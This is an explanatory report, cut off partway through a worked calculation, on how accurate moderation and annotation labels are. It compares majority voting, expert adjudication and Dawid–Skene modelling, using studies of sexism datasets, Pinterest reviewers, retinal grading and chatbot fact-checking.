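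The best measurements come from language models, because researchers can have many of them label the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority label of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost exactly as often as the best single model, whereas independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

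*SynthAVE* (2026), an e-commerce labelling project, found something similar with a larger panel of 21 combinations of models and prompts. It estimated that the panel was equivalent to 2.6 independent votes, because the members' errors had an average correlation of 0.36. The correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.34 for models from different families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, so combining correlated votes can help.

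People may do better. Kohli drew ten human labels for each item and estimated that they were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. But this comparison probably overstates how independent people's votes are. Since the human majority defines the correct answer, a mistake that most people make counts as correct and cannot raise the measured correlation. A fair estimate for harmful content would need a reference that doesn't come from the same kind of annotator, such as careful decisions by the people who wrote the policy.

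### Why rare harm makes disputes mostly false alarms

A single error rate, like the raw percentage of agreement, makes annotators look more accurate than they are when violations are rare, so one has to count missed violations and false alarms separately.

Suppose each annotator catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless posts, independently of the other. Among 10,000 posts, 100 of them violations, the two annotators would on average produce:

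| | Violations | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the post | 64 | 4 |
| One flags it (disputed) | 32 | 388 |
| Neither flags it | 4 | 9,508 |

The annotators disagree on 420 posts, or 4.2%, and only 32 of those (about 8%) are violations. A flag from just one annotator raises the probability of a violation from 1% to 8%, but harmless posts are so common that most disputes are still false alarms. An adjudicator who treats the two answers as equally likely will label far too many posts as violations.

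Her mistakes on those 388 harmless posts largely determine the precision of the positive gold labels, which is the share of posts labelled "violates" that really are violations. The next table assumes that she misses 5% of the real violations sent to her and varies how often she confirms a false alarm.

| How the team decides | Violations found (of 100) | Harmless posts labelled "violates" | Precision |
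|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Treat every dispute as "allowed" | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| Three votes | 90 | 12 | 88% |
| Adjudicator confirms 1% of false alarms | 94 | 8 | 92% |
| Adjudicator confirms 5% of false alarms | 94 | 23 | 80% |
| Adjudicator confirms 20% of false alarms | 94 | 82 | 54% |

An adjudicator who is right on 95% of disputes of either kind therefore produces a less precise set of positives than a third ordinary annotator, who wrongly flags only 2% of harmless posts, though the adjudicator finds a few more violations. In practice, a third annotator would wrongly flag more than 2% of the harmless posts that have already misled someone, so the 88% figure for majority voting is optimistic. The 20% line may be closer to the truth for borderline posts, and at that rate almost half the posts labelled as violations would be harmless.

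Shared mistakes do even more damage here. If the annotators' errors have a correlation of 0.3 on both violations and harmless posts, both annotators flag 62 harmless posts instead of 4. A perfect adjudicator who sees only the disputes can't remove them, and precision falls to 59%. When positives are rare, also sending her the posts that both annotators flagged adds little work, about 130 of the 10,000 posts on top of 294 disputes. Screening programmes in Sweden and Norway already do this, according to Gommers and colleagues, by including images that both radiologists flagged in their consensus meetings.

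Breast-cancer screening provides real data on disagreements about a rare condition. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) audited an English programme in which a third reader settled 5,635 disagreements. The programme recalled 1,519 of the women for further tests and found 128 cancers, so about 2.3% of the disagreements led to a cancer diagnosis. *Cancers detected from Consensus Arbitration* (Robinson and Johnston, 2024) counted 40 cancers among 815 disagreements at a unit in Northern Ireland, or 4.9%. Both percentages may be slightly low because they exclude cancers in women who were not recalled.

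Few disputed items are real cases, but those few can make up a good share of all real cases. In the invented example, 32 of the 96 violations that at least one annotator flagged are in dispute. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined 487,118 Norwegian screenings and found that 697 of the 3,024 cancers detected at screening (23%) came from images on which the two radiologists had disagreed. In Garnett's audit, disputed cases accounted for only 3.6% of all cancers. Marking every dispute "allowed" would therefore lose many of the harder positives, as discarding disputes does.

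Teams can also reduce false alarms slightly, at almost no cost, by changing how they pair readers. In simulations based on Swedish data, Gommers and colleagues paired radiologists who had similar false-alarm rates. The share of healthy women flagged by at least one of the two fell from 4.74% with random pairs to 4.50%, with no significant drop in cancers detected. Two readers who both flag many images tend to flag some of the same ones, so they send fewer healthy women to the adjudicator than if each worked with a more cautious colleague.

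### Estimating who makes which mistakes

These calculations need the annotators' error rates, and comparing annotators with the adjudicated labels does not measure those rates accurately. In the example with e = 0.15 and a correlation of 0.3, annotators checked against a perfect adjudicator's gold labels would seem to be wrong on 8.9% of items instead of 15%, because the gold labels include the errors they agreed on. Researchers who evaluate medical tests call the same procedure discrepancy analysis, in which a further test resolves only the cases where two tests differ. The review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* reports that experts typically advise against it because it biases estimates of accuracy.

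Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate error rates without knowing the correct answers. Klie and colleagues point out that majority voting assumes all annotators are equally reliable and make errors at random. The Dawid–Skene model instead gives each annotator a table with the probability of choosing each label given the true label. For example, an annotator might miss half of all violations but almost never flag a harmless post, so a "violates" label from them is strong evidence, while an "allowed" label is weak evidence.

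The tables and the true labels are both unknown, so the method estimates them in turn. It usually starts by treating the majority labels as true and counting how often each annotator gave each answer. It then uses the resulting tables to calculate how probable each label is for every item, recounts the annotators' answers using those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

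Zhao (2026), in *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise*, a university lecture, works through an item that three people label as positive, negative or neutral in tone. A careful annotator chooses "positive". One who overuses "negative" and one who answers at random both choose "negative", so the majority label is "negative". For each possible true label, the model multiplies how common that label is by the probability of each annotator's answer:

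| True label | How common | Careful one says "positive" | Biased one says "negative" | Random one says "negative" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.0683 |
| Negative | 0.35 | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.0032 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.0016 |

Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives a 93% probability of "positive", 4% of "negative" and 2% of "neutral". The random annotator has no influence, because that annotator's column is the same in every row. The biased annotator has little influence, because that person often answers "negative" whatever the truth. The careful annotator almost never says "positive" wrongly and so outweighs the other two.

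Two annotators' labels are not enough to estimate their error rates. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, compare the number of unknowns with the information available. For a yes/no label, two annotators have two error rates each, and the share of items whose true label is yes is also unknown, which makes five unknowns. Their answers can combine in four ways, but the four counts provide only three independent pieces of information. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns and seven independent pieces of information. A team using dual annotation would therefore need to collect a third label on some items, including some on which the first two annotators agreed, or assume some of the error rates.

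Walter and Irwig's example used chest X-rays of 1,692 workers at asbestos mines and mills, which three radiologists had checked for thickening of the lung lining. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it, that the radiologists missed between 24% and 36% of cases, and that they wrongly flagged between 1% and 3.5% of the other men. Estimates based on the majority opinion put the misses at only 15% to 25%. The model's figures are rough because there were so few positive cases, but majority opinion is clearly biased, because when two radiologists miss the same case, the man is classed as healthy and their misses are not counted as errors.

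### How much Dawid–Skene improves on voting

In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested whether a better method of merging labels also produces a better classifier. The task was to decide whether a product name on a receipt belongs to a category such as milk, which excludes coconut milk. The twelve annotators were simulated. Five had accuracies between 85% and 97%, five between 58% and 72%, and two between 35% and 50%. Each item received three, five or seven votes.

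The Dawid–Skene labels were six to seven percentage points more accurate than the majority labels, but the classifiers trained on them improved by less. F1, which combines precision with the share of positives found, rose by 1.2 to 1.8 points out of 100 for a model that used short sequences of letters. With three votes per item, for example, it rose from 95.6 to 97.3, compared with 99.7 for perfect labels. A weaker model that used whole words gained less than one point, probably because its own limits mattered more than the label errors.

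Beskorovainyi also tested a simpler weighting rule, which raises an annotator's weight after each vote with the consensus and lowers it after each vote against. This barely helped, because good and mediocre annotators both agreed with the consensus more often than not. Both rose to the maximum weight, so the result was close to an ordinary majority vote.

Dawid–Skene's advantage depended on the annotators. Without the two worst ones, its lead in label accuracy shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 points. When annotators missed positives more often than they raised false alarms, it grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points. Harmful-content annotators may well err this way, as the radiologists did, which is a reason to try the method. But half the items in the label-accuracy simulation were positive, far more than on most platforms, and the simulated annotators made independent mistakes, as the model assumes.

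Dawid–Skene assumes that annotators make errors independently, but real annotators and models may not. If most of them make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as a sign of reliability and may give less weight to one that was right. When Kohli applied it to the nine language models, it was right on 70.7% of items in the main dataset, slightly below the 72.0% for majority voting, and it improved on majority voting by less than one percentage point at best on any dataset.

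Medical statisticians have studied the same weakness in simulations. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence biases the estimated error rates, but is still much better than treating one imperfect test as infallible. By the same reasoning, a model that allows for an adjudicator's mistakes should give better estimates than one that takes the adjudicator's decisions as the truth. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* found that the bias grows with the correlation and that the usual checks of model fit often miss the problem. These checks were least able to detect it when the condition was rare or the sample small, as is the case for most categories of harmful content. A team using Dawid–Skene on such data should therefore check its output against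 a random sample of items that an expert has labelled without seeing the votes.

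## How expert resolution compares with majority votes in practice

EDOS (Explainable Detection of Online Sexism), a dataset of 20,000 English posts, lets researchers compare an expert's decisions with majority votes because at least three annotators labelled each post, an expert settled their disputes, and every label is public. Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) built it for a competition between sexism classifiers and describe it in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*. Half the posts come from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network with many far-right users.

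Nineteen trained annotators, all women, applied a detailed written policy, and three of them labelled each post. They decided whether the post was sexist and, if so, chose one of four categories (such as threats or derogation) and one of 11 narrower classes. An expert decided whether a post was sexist whenever the three annotators were not unanimous, but decided the category or class only when no two of them agreed.

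Two of the paper's authors and two of the most experienced annotators acted as experts. Kirk and colleagues don't say whether these annotators could settle disputes over items they had labelled themselves. If they could, they probably confirmed their own labels more often than an outsider would have.

### A pilot with crowdworkers

Kirk and colleagues first tested whether they could use crowdworkers instead, on 200 posts with known labels. They collected seven labels per post from a pool of 176 people. The majority label was right on 96% of the 57 sexist posts but only 4% of the other 143. Overall, it was right on about 30% of posts, while labelling every post "not sexist" would have been right on 72%. More votes would not have helped, because the typical crowdworker mislabelled the posts that were not sexist.

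The trained annotators' majority vote was right on 96% of the 200 posts. Trained annotators also did much better than the crowd on the harder questions about the 57 sexist posts. They chose the right category for 84% of these posts and the right class for 72%, compared with 28% and 14% for the crowd.

The pilot probably overstates the effect of training. The 19 annotators had to pass an entrance test of 200 posts, apparently the same 200 used in the pilot, so anyone who did badly on them never joined the group. Their majority label for each post also seems to be based on 19 votes instead of seven.

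In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), 43 crowdworkers relabelled 1,200 EDOS posts and 400 posts from another misogyny dataset, with up to 23 labels per post. By majority vote, they labelled 406 of the EDOS posts sexist, compared with 299 in the original labels. Across both datasets, the new majority label matched the original on 70.8% of posts, but labelling every post harmless would have matched on 78%.

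Jiang and colleagues wanted to record a range of views rather than reproduce the original labels. But Krippendorff's alpha among their crowdworkers was 0.02, so the workers agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. A majority of such votes carries little information, however many there are. Both crowd experiments are therefore poor evidence of how well voting works when annotators know the policy.

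### How often the experts overturned the majority

With trained annotators, the two methods gave much more similar results. Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) calculated majority votes from the individual EDOS labels in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*. These votes matched the gold label on 96.6% of posts for the yes/no question, 85.4% for the category and 84.4% for the class.

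Part of this match is automatic. When all three annotators agreed on whether a post was sexist, their answer to that question became the gold label without expert review, so the majority always matched it. Measuring how often the experts sided with the majority therefore requires leaving out the unanimous posts.

Pandya and colleagues don't report how many posts were unanimous, but one can calculate it from another of their results. They also compared the gold label with the minority label, meaning the one that the fewest annotators chose, and found a match on 85.1% of posts. (On a unanimous post, the minority label is simply the label everyone chose.) Let d be the share of posts in dispute and o the overturn rate, the share of disputed posts on which the expert rejects the majority label. On a disputed yes/no post, the expert must agree with either the majority or the minority, so:

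majority match = 1 − do = 0.966

minority match = 1 − d + do = 0.851

Adding the two lines gives 2 − d = 1.817, so the disagreement rate d is about 0.18. The first line then gives an overturn rate of 0.034 / 0.183, which is coincidentally also about 0.18. The annotators disagreed on roughly 3,650 of the 20,000 posts, and the experts overturned the majority on about 670 of them. The experts therefore agreed with the majority on 82% of the disputed posts, well below the headline figure of 97%.

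Kirk and colleagues released every annotator's labels, so anyone can check this estimate by counting. *Explaining Matters* (Khan, Jhumka and Pergola, 2025) reports that the three annotators chose the same narrow class for about 17% of the posts with the gold label "sexist". That figure is compatible with the estimate but also with many others, because it leaves out all other posts, and annotators can agree that a post is sexist and still choose different narrow classes.

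Pandya and colleagues also report how many posts each method labels sexist: 24.4% for the majority, 27.9% for the minority label and 24.3% for the experts. Combined with the match rates, these shares show which way the experts moved the labels:

| Annotators who chose "sexist" | Share of all posts | Majority label | How often the expert disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 17.0% | Sexist | No expert review |
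| 2 of 3 | 7.4% | Sexist | 24% |
| 1 of 3 | 10.9% | Not sexist | 15% |
| 0 of 3 | 64.7% | Not sexist | No expert review |

The experts changed about 350 majority labels from "sexist" to "not sexist" and about 325 from "not sexist" to "sexist", so the total number of "sexist" labels barely changed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that experts label more posts as sexist than a majority does, but their own counts show very slightly fewer. A team that compared only the totals would think the experts had changed almost nothing, even though they decided 30% of the final "sexist" labels.

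Expert adjudication and majority vote disagree on 3.4% of the yes/no labels, so replacing one with the other cannot change the dataset's accuracy by more than 3.4 percentage points. Adjudication can change accuracy more in projects whose annotators disagree more often. In the Arabic dataset presented in *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three annotators split over whether a comment was sexist in 34.1% of cases. Fleiss' kappa was 0.53, compared with about 0.68 when calculated from the EDOS figures.

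The match rates of 85.4% for category and 84.4% for class need more caution. If two annotators chose the same class, the project's rules made that class the gold label, so an expert could not overturn it. Most of the mismatches must therefore come from posts on which no class had a majority. Pandya and colleagues don't explain how they picked a "majority" label for such posts. The choice matters because the three annotators gave three different answers on about 38% of the sexist posts, based on the figures that Khan and colleagues give for each class. The mismatches, about 15%, mainly reflect the arbitrary choice among tied labels, so they don't measure how often experts overturned a majority.

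### Rare classes

Majority voting would have produced no label for most of those three-way splits, which were concentrated in some of the rarest and most subtle classes. Pandya and colleagues identify five classes as hard to recognise. The table shows the share of labels that each method assigns to these classes, and Khan and colleagues' figures for how often all three annotators differed.

| Class | Majority vote | Expert | Minority label | Three different answers |
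|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats of harm | 0.9% | 1.8% | 2.5% | 44% |
| Dehumanising attacks and sexual objectification | 6.5% | 5.7% | 10.3% | 40% |
| Backhanded compliments | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.4% | 79% |
| Condescending explanations | 0.9% | 1.2% | 4.6% | 57% |
| Support for mistreating individual women | 1.8% | 2.1% | 5.4% | 51% |
| All five | 10.9% | 12.0% | 26.1% | 50% |

The three annotators never all agreed that a post was a backhanded compliment. They gave three different answers on 79% of the 91 posts with that gold label, compared with 22% of the posts with casual slurs and insults. Experts therefore assigned most of the backhanded compliment labels in the dataset.

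Majority votes may lose subtle classes because a post can fit several classes when annotators must choose one. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a joke about a woman who drove into a garage door. The joke praises women as good stunt drivers, then says they are bad at everything else. One annotator chose "backhanded compliment", but the majority chose the more obvious "descriptive attack". Both answers are defensible, and Pandya and colleagues suggest that most annotators will pick the one that is easier to recognise. An expert can apply the codebook's rule about which class takes priority, if it has one.

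The experts roughly doubled the shares of threats and backhanded compliments, but they reduced the share of dehumanising attacks. The overall increase, from 10.9% to 12.0%, is small. In a second breakdown in the same paper, majority votes assigned three of the five classes more often than the experts did. This breakdown is probably less reliable, because it matches Kirk and colleagues' published class sizes less closely than the figures in the table do. The evidence that adjudication recovers rare classes is good for backhanded compliments but weak for the rest.

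### Votes scored against a separate expert test set

The EDOS experts reviewed only disputes, so much of their match with the majority is automatic. The image-sharing platform Pinterest avoids this problem by having specialists label every item in its test set, whether or not the ordinary reviewers would have agreed on it. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains how the test set is built.

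Pinterest draws candidates from user reports and from samples of what people see on the platform. Choosing at random would mostly add more of what the set already contains, so Pinterest trains a model to estimate, from an image's visual features, how likely such an image is to be in the set already, and prioritizes candidates with low scores. Specialists in the policy label the chosen images and make the final decisions. The team then publishes the result as a fixed, numbered version, linked to the policy version the specialists applied. To find gaps, the team sorts images into 256 visual groups and counts how many the set covers.

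When Pinterest changes a policy, the specialists relabel the existing set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows which items are now classified differently. The company can then test its reviewers against the new labels, which guards against shared mistakes from an outdated codebook. Tian and colleagues don't say how many specialists label each item or how they resolve their own disagreements.

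Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, used such expert labels to score trained, non-specialist professional reviewers. They compared one reviewer's decision with the majority vote of three in two unnamed policy areas. Tian and colleagues made the same comparison for adult content. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

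| Policy area | F1 | Precision | Violations found | Harmless items wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A (Dobi and colleagues) | +3.4 | +3.4 | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| Area B (Dobi and colleagues) | +2.7 | +2.6 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Adult content (Tian and colleagues) | +3.4 | +2.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 |

Voting helped on every measure, and by similar amounts each time. The F1 scores understate the benefit of fewer false alarms, because about half the items in the adult-content test set are violations, while violations are rare on the platform. If 100 of 10,000 posts were violations, lowering the false-alarm rate on harmless posts by 1.9 percentage points would prevent 188 false alarms, more than the total number of violations.

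Pinterest keeps the absolute scores confidential, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement is. A gain of 3.4 points would remove a third of the shortfall from a perfect score if a single reviewer's F1 were 90, but only a ninth if it were 70. On adult content, voting raised accuracy by 3.6 points. It would have raised it by almost nine if three reviewers had each been wrong 15% of the time, independently of one another. Pinterest's reviewers are therefore either wrong far less often than that or tend to be wrong about the same items.

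Specialists had reviewed the gold labels for area A again before the test. Dobi and colleagues don't say which items the specialists rechecked. If the specialists concentrated on items where reviewers had contradicted the gold label, every correction would have raised the reviewers' scores, while mistakes that the reviewers shared with the specialists would have stayed in the gold labels.

The benchmark measures how much two extra reviewers add to one. Neither paper scores a procedure in which a specialist settles only the disputes between two reviewers, so they don't show how much an expert would add. Pinterest could test this without collecting new reviewer labels if it kept each reviewer's answer. It would take two reviewers' answers for each item, have a specialist who had not worked on the gold set decide the disputes, and compare the result with the three-vote majority.

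### Specialists before and after they conferred

Medical researchers compared the methods more directly several years earlier. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) studied retinal photographs of people with diabetes, which can damage the small blood vessels in the retina. Doctors grade this damage as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage, in which new vessels grow).

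Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade each photograph independently, then review every photograph on which they had differed, partly in live meetings, until all three agreed. The researchers call this adjudication, although it is a discussion among the original annotators. The majority grade differed from the final consensus on 113 of the 1,813 usable photographs (6.2%). The consensus was more severe on 97 of these and milder on 16.

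The majority vote therefore missed disease far more often than it reported disease that wasn't there. It found 185 of the 210 cases that the consensus graded moderate or worse (88.1%) and wrongly put ten other photographs in that group. Individual specialists had found between 74% and 82% of the cases. The majority missed mild disease even more often, grading 58 of 125 mild cases as healthy. Something similar could happen with veiled hostility in a post if one careful annotator notices it and two others don't. She would be outvoted, but in a discussion she could show the others what they missed.

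A separate group of three ophthalmologists, eye doctors without the specialists' extra training in the retina, graded the same photographs. Their majority found 176 of the 210 cases. One of the retina specialists examined the 193 photographs on which this majority differed from the consensus and recorded the likely reason for each difference. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the vessels that are an early sign of damage. Another 20% involved disagreement over whether a mark was real or came from dust or a lens fault, and 16% over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a bleed. A grader can correct many such mistakes by looking again with the feature pointed out, and much of the benefit of adjudication may come from this second look, regardless of the grader's expertise.

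Not all of the 113 changes were corrections, however. During the meetings, the specialists found that the official definitions left some boundaries unclear, for example between moderate and severe disease in an eye with many bleeds. They agreed on more precise definitions, and many of their disputes then disappeared. So the earlier votes are being judged partly by rules that did not exist when the specialists voted. In a fairer test, they would have graded a fresh set of photographs under the refined definitions and then taken a vote.

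### Effects on trained classifiers

Better labels are worth paying for mainly if they lead to better classifiers or to more trustworthy tests of them. Pandya and colleagues trained two widely used language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the majority labels and on the expert labels from EDOS. The scores are F1 averaged over the possible labels, so that rare classes count as much as common ones:

| Question | BERT, majority | BERT, expert | RoBERTa, majority | RoBERTa, expert |
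|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist or not | 79.9 | 80.8 | 80.1 | 78.6 |
| Four categories | 46.8 | 73.6 | 47.5 | 66.3 |
| Eleven classes | 27.7 | 62.3 | 26.2 | 63.3 |

For the yes/no question, the choice between expert labels and majority votes made no clear difference. BERT did slightly better with expert labels and RoBERTa slightly worse, but both gaps are within the variation between training runs. This is unsurprising, since only 3.4% of the labels differ.

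The enormous gains reported on the harder questions are difficult to believe. In Kirk and colleagues' competition on this dataset, the best of 63 systems scored 56.1 on the eleven classes, and the organisers' own simpler models reached about 30. Khan and colleagues later reported a record of 60.2, using several models together and extra training examples. An ordinary BERT model would be unlikely to beat all of these. Pandya and colleagues used different splits of the data, which may explain part of the discrepancy, but the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

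Another problem is that Pandya and colleagues appear to have tested each model on the same kind of labels it was trained on. If so, a high score means that the labels are easy to predict from the text, which is desirable but does not make them right. An expert who applied a crude rule with perfect consistency would produce very predictable labels. Testing both models on the same independently labelled posts would give a fair comparison.

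The models also differed in how often they predicted the rare classes. After training on majority labels, BERT classified 0.15% of the sexist posts as condescending explanations and 0.37% as backhanded compliments. After training on expert labels, it classified 1.5% and 1.6% that way. Models tend to rarely predict classes with few training examples, so a small difference in the labels can become a large one in the predictions. The published figures do not show how many of the additional predictions were correct.

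Krause and colleagues reported that a small number of adjudicated labels can be enough to improve a model. They trained their model on about 1.67 million photographs with ordinary labels. They used the 3,737 photographs with consensus grades, 0.22% of the total, only to choose between versions of the model and adjust its settings. For moderate or worse disease, the area under the curve (AUC) rose from 0.942 for their earlier model to 0.986. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one. The journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards* (2018), gives the earlier model's AUC as 0.934.

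That improvement cannot all be due to the consensus grades. For the later model, Krause and colleagues also added training data, changed the network's design and increased the image resolution from 299 to 779 pixels a side. Higher resolution alone raised the AUC from 0.942 to 0.960. They did not train an otherwise identical model tuned on majority grades, so the adjudicated set's contribution is unknown.

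The consensus grades were more clearly useful for testing models. When Krause and colleagues scored models against the majority grades for mild or worse disease, higher image resolution seemed to improve the AUC by less than 0.01. Scored against the consensus, the same change raised it from 0.952 to 0.984. The majority tended to miss very small signs of disease, which are invisible at low resolution, so a model that learned to detect them scored little better against the majority grades. Similarly, a team that tests a hate-speech classifier on majority labels could reject a version that had learned to recognise veiled hostility.

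In one dataset, the way experts settled disagreements made almost no difference to model performance. For *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (Aubreville, Bertram and colleagues, 2020), two pathologists independently labelled 39,868 candidate dividing cells in tumours from 21 dogs and disagreed on 1,268 (3.2%). In one version of the final dataset, the two pathologists settled these disagreements by consensus. In another, a third pathologist cast the deciding vote. Models trained and tested on the two versions had F1 scores of 0.790 and 0.791.

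The two versions could hardly have produced different results. The consensus version contained only 30 more dividing cells than the other, which had 13,907, although more labels may have changed in both directions and cancelled out. Both methods relied on experienced pathologists. The test therefore provides little evidence about replacing an expert with an ordinary annotator, or about datasets in which a fifth of the items are disputed. Other improvements to the same dataset had a much larger effect. Aubreville and colleagues used a model to look for cells the pathologists had overlooked, then had the pathologists recheck labels that looked out of place, including some they had agreed on. Over these steps, F1 rose from 0.707 to 0.791.

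### The expert label as the yardstick

Most of these comparisons treat the expert label as correct by definition, so the majority vote can equal the expert's accuracy but not exceed it. Whenever an EDOS expert overturned a vote, the match rate fell, even if the expert was wrong. The retina specialists' votes were likewise rated less accurate than a consensus that the same three people reached afterwards.

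When an expert overturns the majority on a yes/no label, one of them must be right, provided the post has a correct label. The expert labels in EDOS are therefore more accurate overall than the majority labels only if the experts were right on more than half of the roughly 670 posts where they overturned the majority. New reviewers who knew the policy, but saw neither the votes nor the expert's answer, could test this by relabelling a few hundred of those posts. Neither Kirk and colleagues nor Pandya and colleagues report such a check.

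Kirk and colleagues did find errors in the gold labels. The ten best systems in the competition all differed from the gold label on 162 of the 4,000 test posts. Two of the authors inspected 100 of these posts and judged the gold label wrong on 24, mostly because sexist posts had been labelled as not sexist. If the rest of the 162 were similar, about 1% of the test set was mislabelled in this group alone. Kirk and colleagues thought that nine of the 24 could go either way, depending on context or a slightly different reading of the guidelines. They don't report how many of the 24 labels came from an expert and how many from three annotators who agreed.

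Pinterest's test set is less circular because its specialists label items independently of the reviewers being evaluated. Treating the specialists' answers as correct is also easier to defend, because they are judging whether an item breaks Pinterest's own policy, and the company can decide what its policy means. Medical researchers can sometimes go further and check a grade against other evidence, such as a biopsy or a more detailed scan, but no comparable test exists for whether a post is sexist.

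When experts disagree, the choice of expert can considerably change the labels used for evaluation. For *BiaSWE* (2025), a dataset of 450 Swedish posts, two to four experts judged whether each post contained hate speech. They agreed unanimously on 334 posts, including 172 that they labelled as hate speech. At least one expert found hate speech in 288 posts. A test set that used a single expert's answer for each post could contain between 172 and 288 posts labelled as hate speech, depending on whose answers it used.

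## Whether a second adjudicator would decide the same way

An adjudicated label is reproducible if new people, following the same procedure on the same item, reach the same label. The only direct way to measure this is to repeat the procedure and compare the two sets of final labels. A full repetition needs new annotators as well as a new adjudicator, because the annotators' disagreements determine which items the adjudicator sees. Another pair of annotators might both miss the news story behind the invented comment about refugee housing and agree on "allowed", so no adjudicator would see it. An easier test keeps the original disputes and replaces only the adjudicator.

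The agreement figures in dataset papers usually don't measure whether a second adjudicator would decide the same way, because they compare the first annotators before anyone adjudicates. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which presents a dataset for models that decide whether to allow, warn about, review or refuse a request, two annotators chose the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items. Adjudication then settled 4,964 items, including 932 on which the annotators agreed with each other but a model disagreed. About 18% of the final labels therefore come from adjudication, and the 85.5% doesn't measure how consistent those decisions are.

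Final labels can be far more reproducible than the individual judgements behind them. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, had crowdworkers rate the similarity of 353 word pairs, collecting 13 ratings per pair, and then repeated the exercise. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while the averages of 13 had 0.940. Wong and Paritosh recommend publishing both figures. Averaging cancels out individual quirks, and a standard formula predicts the gain from the number of ratings, but they know of no equivalent for majority votes on yes/no labels. When one adjudicator decides alone, her quirks are not averaged out, so her reproducibility has to be measured.

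The rate at which two adjudicators disagree also sets a minimum for their error rate. If a yes/no item has a correct label and they answer differently, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Agreement doesn't set a maximum, because both may make the same mistake.

### Medical chatbot answers judged twice

*Beyond Majority Vote* compares adjudicators' decisions on MDHJudgments, a dataset of 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The researchers had told the chatbot to insert a factual error in 140 of the answers. They split the answers into sections at line breaks, and 20 first readers marked whether each section contained an error. The readers were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers.

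Several readers judged 1,741 sections that they all thought made a factual claim. They disagreed on 402, unanimously found no error in 1,333, and unanimously found an error in only six. The researchers also had a language model, GPT-5, look for errors, and used its answers to choose more sections for adjudication:

| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First readers disagreed | 402 |
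| Only the language model found an error | 389 |
| The chatbot had been told to insert an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First readers found an error and the model did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Each of the 834 sections went to at least one medical expert and at least one fact checker. The 21 experts relied on what they already knew, while the 156 fact checkers had to look for a published source. Experts found errors in 692 sections and fact checkers in 596.

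A single first reader caught only about a fifth of the errors, whether the experts or the fact checkers decided what counted as an error. The language model caught 71% of the errors the experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact checkers confirmed. Surprisingly, the medical professionals did worst among the first readers, catching 12% of the errors the experts confirmed, compared with 22% for the students and 37% for the AI researchers. The gap may be because the students and researchers had to find a source for each answer and the professionals did not, although the groups also read different sections.

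The experts' questionnaire may have inflated the number of errors. Experts read that earlier reviewers had noticed problems, then gave a first judgement. Those who found no error, or said they would need to do research, had to judge the section again, assuming that the reviewers' comments were correct. This raised the share of judgements that found an error from 65% to 85%. Experts who had found an error at first did not have to judge again. They could go back and change their answer, but the procedure mostly pushed experts towards finding errors. It probably also made them agree with each other more often.

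The same researchers tried their procedure on MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers with expert labels. New experts reviewed 124 sections on which the language model and the original label differed. They confirmed 51 of the 65 errors that only the model had flagged, but just 32 of the 59 that only the original annotators had recorded. These 59 were probably among the more doubtful cases, since the model had not flagged them. However, the new experts used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's, which should have led them to confirm more of the original labels.

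### Why 81% agreement gives an alpha near zero

A small subset of the 834 sections went to two medical experts, and another subset went to two fact checkers:

| | Two medical experts | Two fact checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Both found an error | 90 | 118 |
| Both found no error | 2 | 19 |
| They disagreed | 22 | 66 |
| Agreement | 81% | 67% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.05 | 0.15 |

Alpha compares the observed disagreement with what chance would produce. The experts made 228 judgements on 114 sections, of which 2 × 90 + 22 = 202 were "error" and 2 × 2 + 22 = 26 were "no error". The observed disagreement, D_o, is 22/114 = 0.193. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the probability that two judgements drawn at random from the 228 would differ:

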